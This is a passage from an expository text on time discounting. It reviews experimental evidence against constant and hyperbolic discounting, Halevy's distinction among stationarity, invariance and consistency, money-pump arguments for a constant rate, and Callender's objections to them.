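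Daniel Read did this in 2001 with three consecutive eight-month periods. Manzini and Mariotti report that the discount rates were about the same in all three, which hyperbolic discounting does not predict. Read's results fitted subadditive discounting, where people discount more in total when an interval is split into parts than when it is treated as a whole, as in the example with 0.49 and 0.6. (Ok and Masatlioglu use the term for the opposite pattern.) In *Preferences over Time and under Uncertainty* (2021), al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that splitting an interval may draw attention to the passage of time.

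In 2000, Roelofsma and Read looked for cycles directly. According to Manzini and Mariotti, most of the choices over time in that experiment were intransitive. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had earlier found cycles in 15% of their subjects, in an experiment that was not designed to find them.

Dohmen and colleagues (2017) later studied large representative samples, controlling for the risk that a delayed payment never arrives, for the curvature of the utility function, and for preferences that change with the date. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, the subjects' choices still fitted subadditive discounting.

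None of this tests whether people change their minds, because the subjects answer all the questions at one time. Somebody who prefers $100 now but is willing to wait for $110 a year from now has stated two preferences about different pairs of rewards, and she may still wait when the year is over. Her answers violate stationarity, because delaying both rewards by a year reverses her ranking. Callender uses a result by the economist Yoram Halevy to separate this condition from two others:

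- Consistency: she ranks the same pair at the same dates in the same way when she is asked again later.
- Invariance: she ranks rewards with the same delays in the same way whatever the date on which she is asked.

Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. A person who violates stationarity may therefore still be consistent if she also violates invariance, as she does when her discount weights are attached to fixed dates.

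Janssens and colleagues (2017) tested all three conditions by questioning people in rural Nigeria at two times. Callender reports that 43.4% violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. People violated invariance most often. Those who were inconsistent without violating stationarity tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change a plan.

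Money creates a similar difficulty even in single-day experiments. Someone who is short of cash this week but expects to be paid next week may prefer $100 now without discounting the future. Manzini and Mariotti credit Jawwad Noor with showing that constant discounting can explain the main anomalies, including the reversals, if subjects expect their wealth to change. They also point out that choices between single dated rewards cannot determine γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 and utility u makes the same choices between such rewards as one with γ = 0.81 and utility u².

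Other results fit neither a constant rate nor a falling one. Sayman and Öncüler found people who preferred the smaller, earlier reward while both were distant and switched to the larger one when the smaller was about to arrive. In a classroom experiment with hypothetical payments, the economist Ariel Rubinstein found that most students preferred a payment of 997 to a payment of 1,000 one step later. But they preferred four payments of 1,000 to four payments of 997 that each came one step earlier. The dates in the series were no later than those in the single choice. If an agent's impatience falls with distance and an extra 3 isn't worth a step of waiting at a distant date, it shouldn't be worth one at a nearer date either, so the agent should choose the four payments of 997.

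Rubinstein explains the usual reversal without a discount curve. He proposes that people ignore differences that seem small. Today and tomorrow seem different, but a delay of a year seems much the same as a delay of a year and a day, so people choosing between the two later dates compare only the amounts.

Strong evidence shows that people don't discount at a constant γ, but the evidence that they discount hyperbolically is much weaker. An economist who fits a hyperbola to the answers Thaler collected could easily predict reversals that never happen and fail to predict cycles that do.

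### Money pumps and the case for a constant rate

Paul Samuelson introduced constant discounting into economics in 1937, but he did not present it as a standard of rationality. Callender notes that Samuelson called many of its assumptions arbitrary. The claim that rational agents discount at a constant rate came later and rests largely on the threat of exploitation. For instance, Weikard (2001) argues in *Zeitpräferenz und Zeitkonsistenz* that a money pump shows time inconsistency to be irrational.

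To illustrate the argument, suppose the agent with the schedule 1/(1+t) owns a claim to 6 at a delay of one step. A trader offers to replace it with a claim to 10 that pays one step later, for a fee of 0.2. The agent accepts, because the change is worth 0.33 to it. A step later, the trader offers an immediate 6 for the claim to 10, for a fee of 0.5. The agent now values the 6 at 1 more than the claim, so it accepts again. It has paid 0.7 in fees and has the 6 it started with.

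This pump works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated one foresees that it would take the 6 and refuses to pay the opening 0.2. But another trader could exploit its foresight. Suppose the agent owns the claim to 10, and the trader threatens to offer an immediate 6 for it at the next step unless the agent pays him 0.3 now. The agent knows that it would accept the 6, which is worth 3 to it at present. Paying the trader leaves it with 3.33 − 0.3 = 3.03, which is more than 3, so the agent pays to keep a claim it already owns. An agent with a constant γ above 0.6 would ignore the threat and refuse the 6.

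Agents with interval-dependent factors are easier to exploit because their preferences cycle at a single moment. The agent with factors of 0.7 and 0.6 would trade 55 now for 99 after two steps, then trade that for 70 after one step, and then trade that for 54 now, losing 1 in a single conversation. Foresight can block this series of trades, but the pump in which the payment comes first also works here.

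Callender doubts that the possibility of such losses shows that anyone is irrational. To exploit an inconsistent agent, a trader has to know that it will change its mind and at what prices, and most people never meet such a trader. An agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 is inconsistent. Changing the last weight to 0.25 would make it consistent, but if each step lasts half a lifetime, nobody will ever notice the difference. Constant discounters can also ruin themselves, since a constant rate can be arbitrarily steep. Callender describes someone who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday.

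The pump also doesn't show that a discount rate must be constant. Agents that restart their schedule are vulnerable to it, but an agent whose weights belong to fixed dates never reverses a choice, even if its discount rate is different every year. Deriving a constant rate from consistency also requires invariance. Callender builds what he considers the best argument for invariance from a principle found in Sidgwick and Rawls, that something's position in time alone is no reason to care about it more or less. Invariance and consistency together imply stationarity, which implies a constant rate when combined with a few standard axioms.

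This principle seems too strong for the purpose. If position in time never matters in itself, an agent has no reason to be impatient, so the principle rules out a constant γ of 0.9 as well as hyperbolic discounting. It allows discounting only for things that come with time, such as the risk of dying, and these need not stay constant.

Callender's own objection is that we can't separate time from what comes with it. People age, their tastes change, and they expect to live less than a century. A creature whose preferences were unaffected by these things would be so unlike us that its discount rate would be no guide to ours. He compares discounting over time with discounting over distance, where nobody looks for a single rate because the roads, noise and smells in between are what matter.

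Callender also rejects consistency as a general requirement. If someone buys a bright orange car because she wanted one ten years ago, her loyalty to the earlier preference seems odd rather than rational. This objection applies to agents whose tastes or information change, so it doesn't defend the naive agent in the detour with β = 0.5, which has the same utilities at every step and learns nothing. Callender accepts that a constant rate makes sense where such changes are negligible, as when someone sets an alarm at night for work the next morning.

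The naive agent in the detour also loses without a trader. At every step it plans to leave A at the next step, but it never does. At γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 12 more than staying forever, even by the standard the agent applies at the moment of choice, so it does worse by that standard at every step. This is true even if one defends the agent by saying that it always does what it prefers at the time and that its earlier plans don't bind it.
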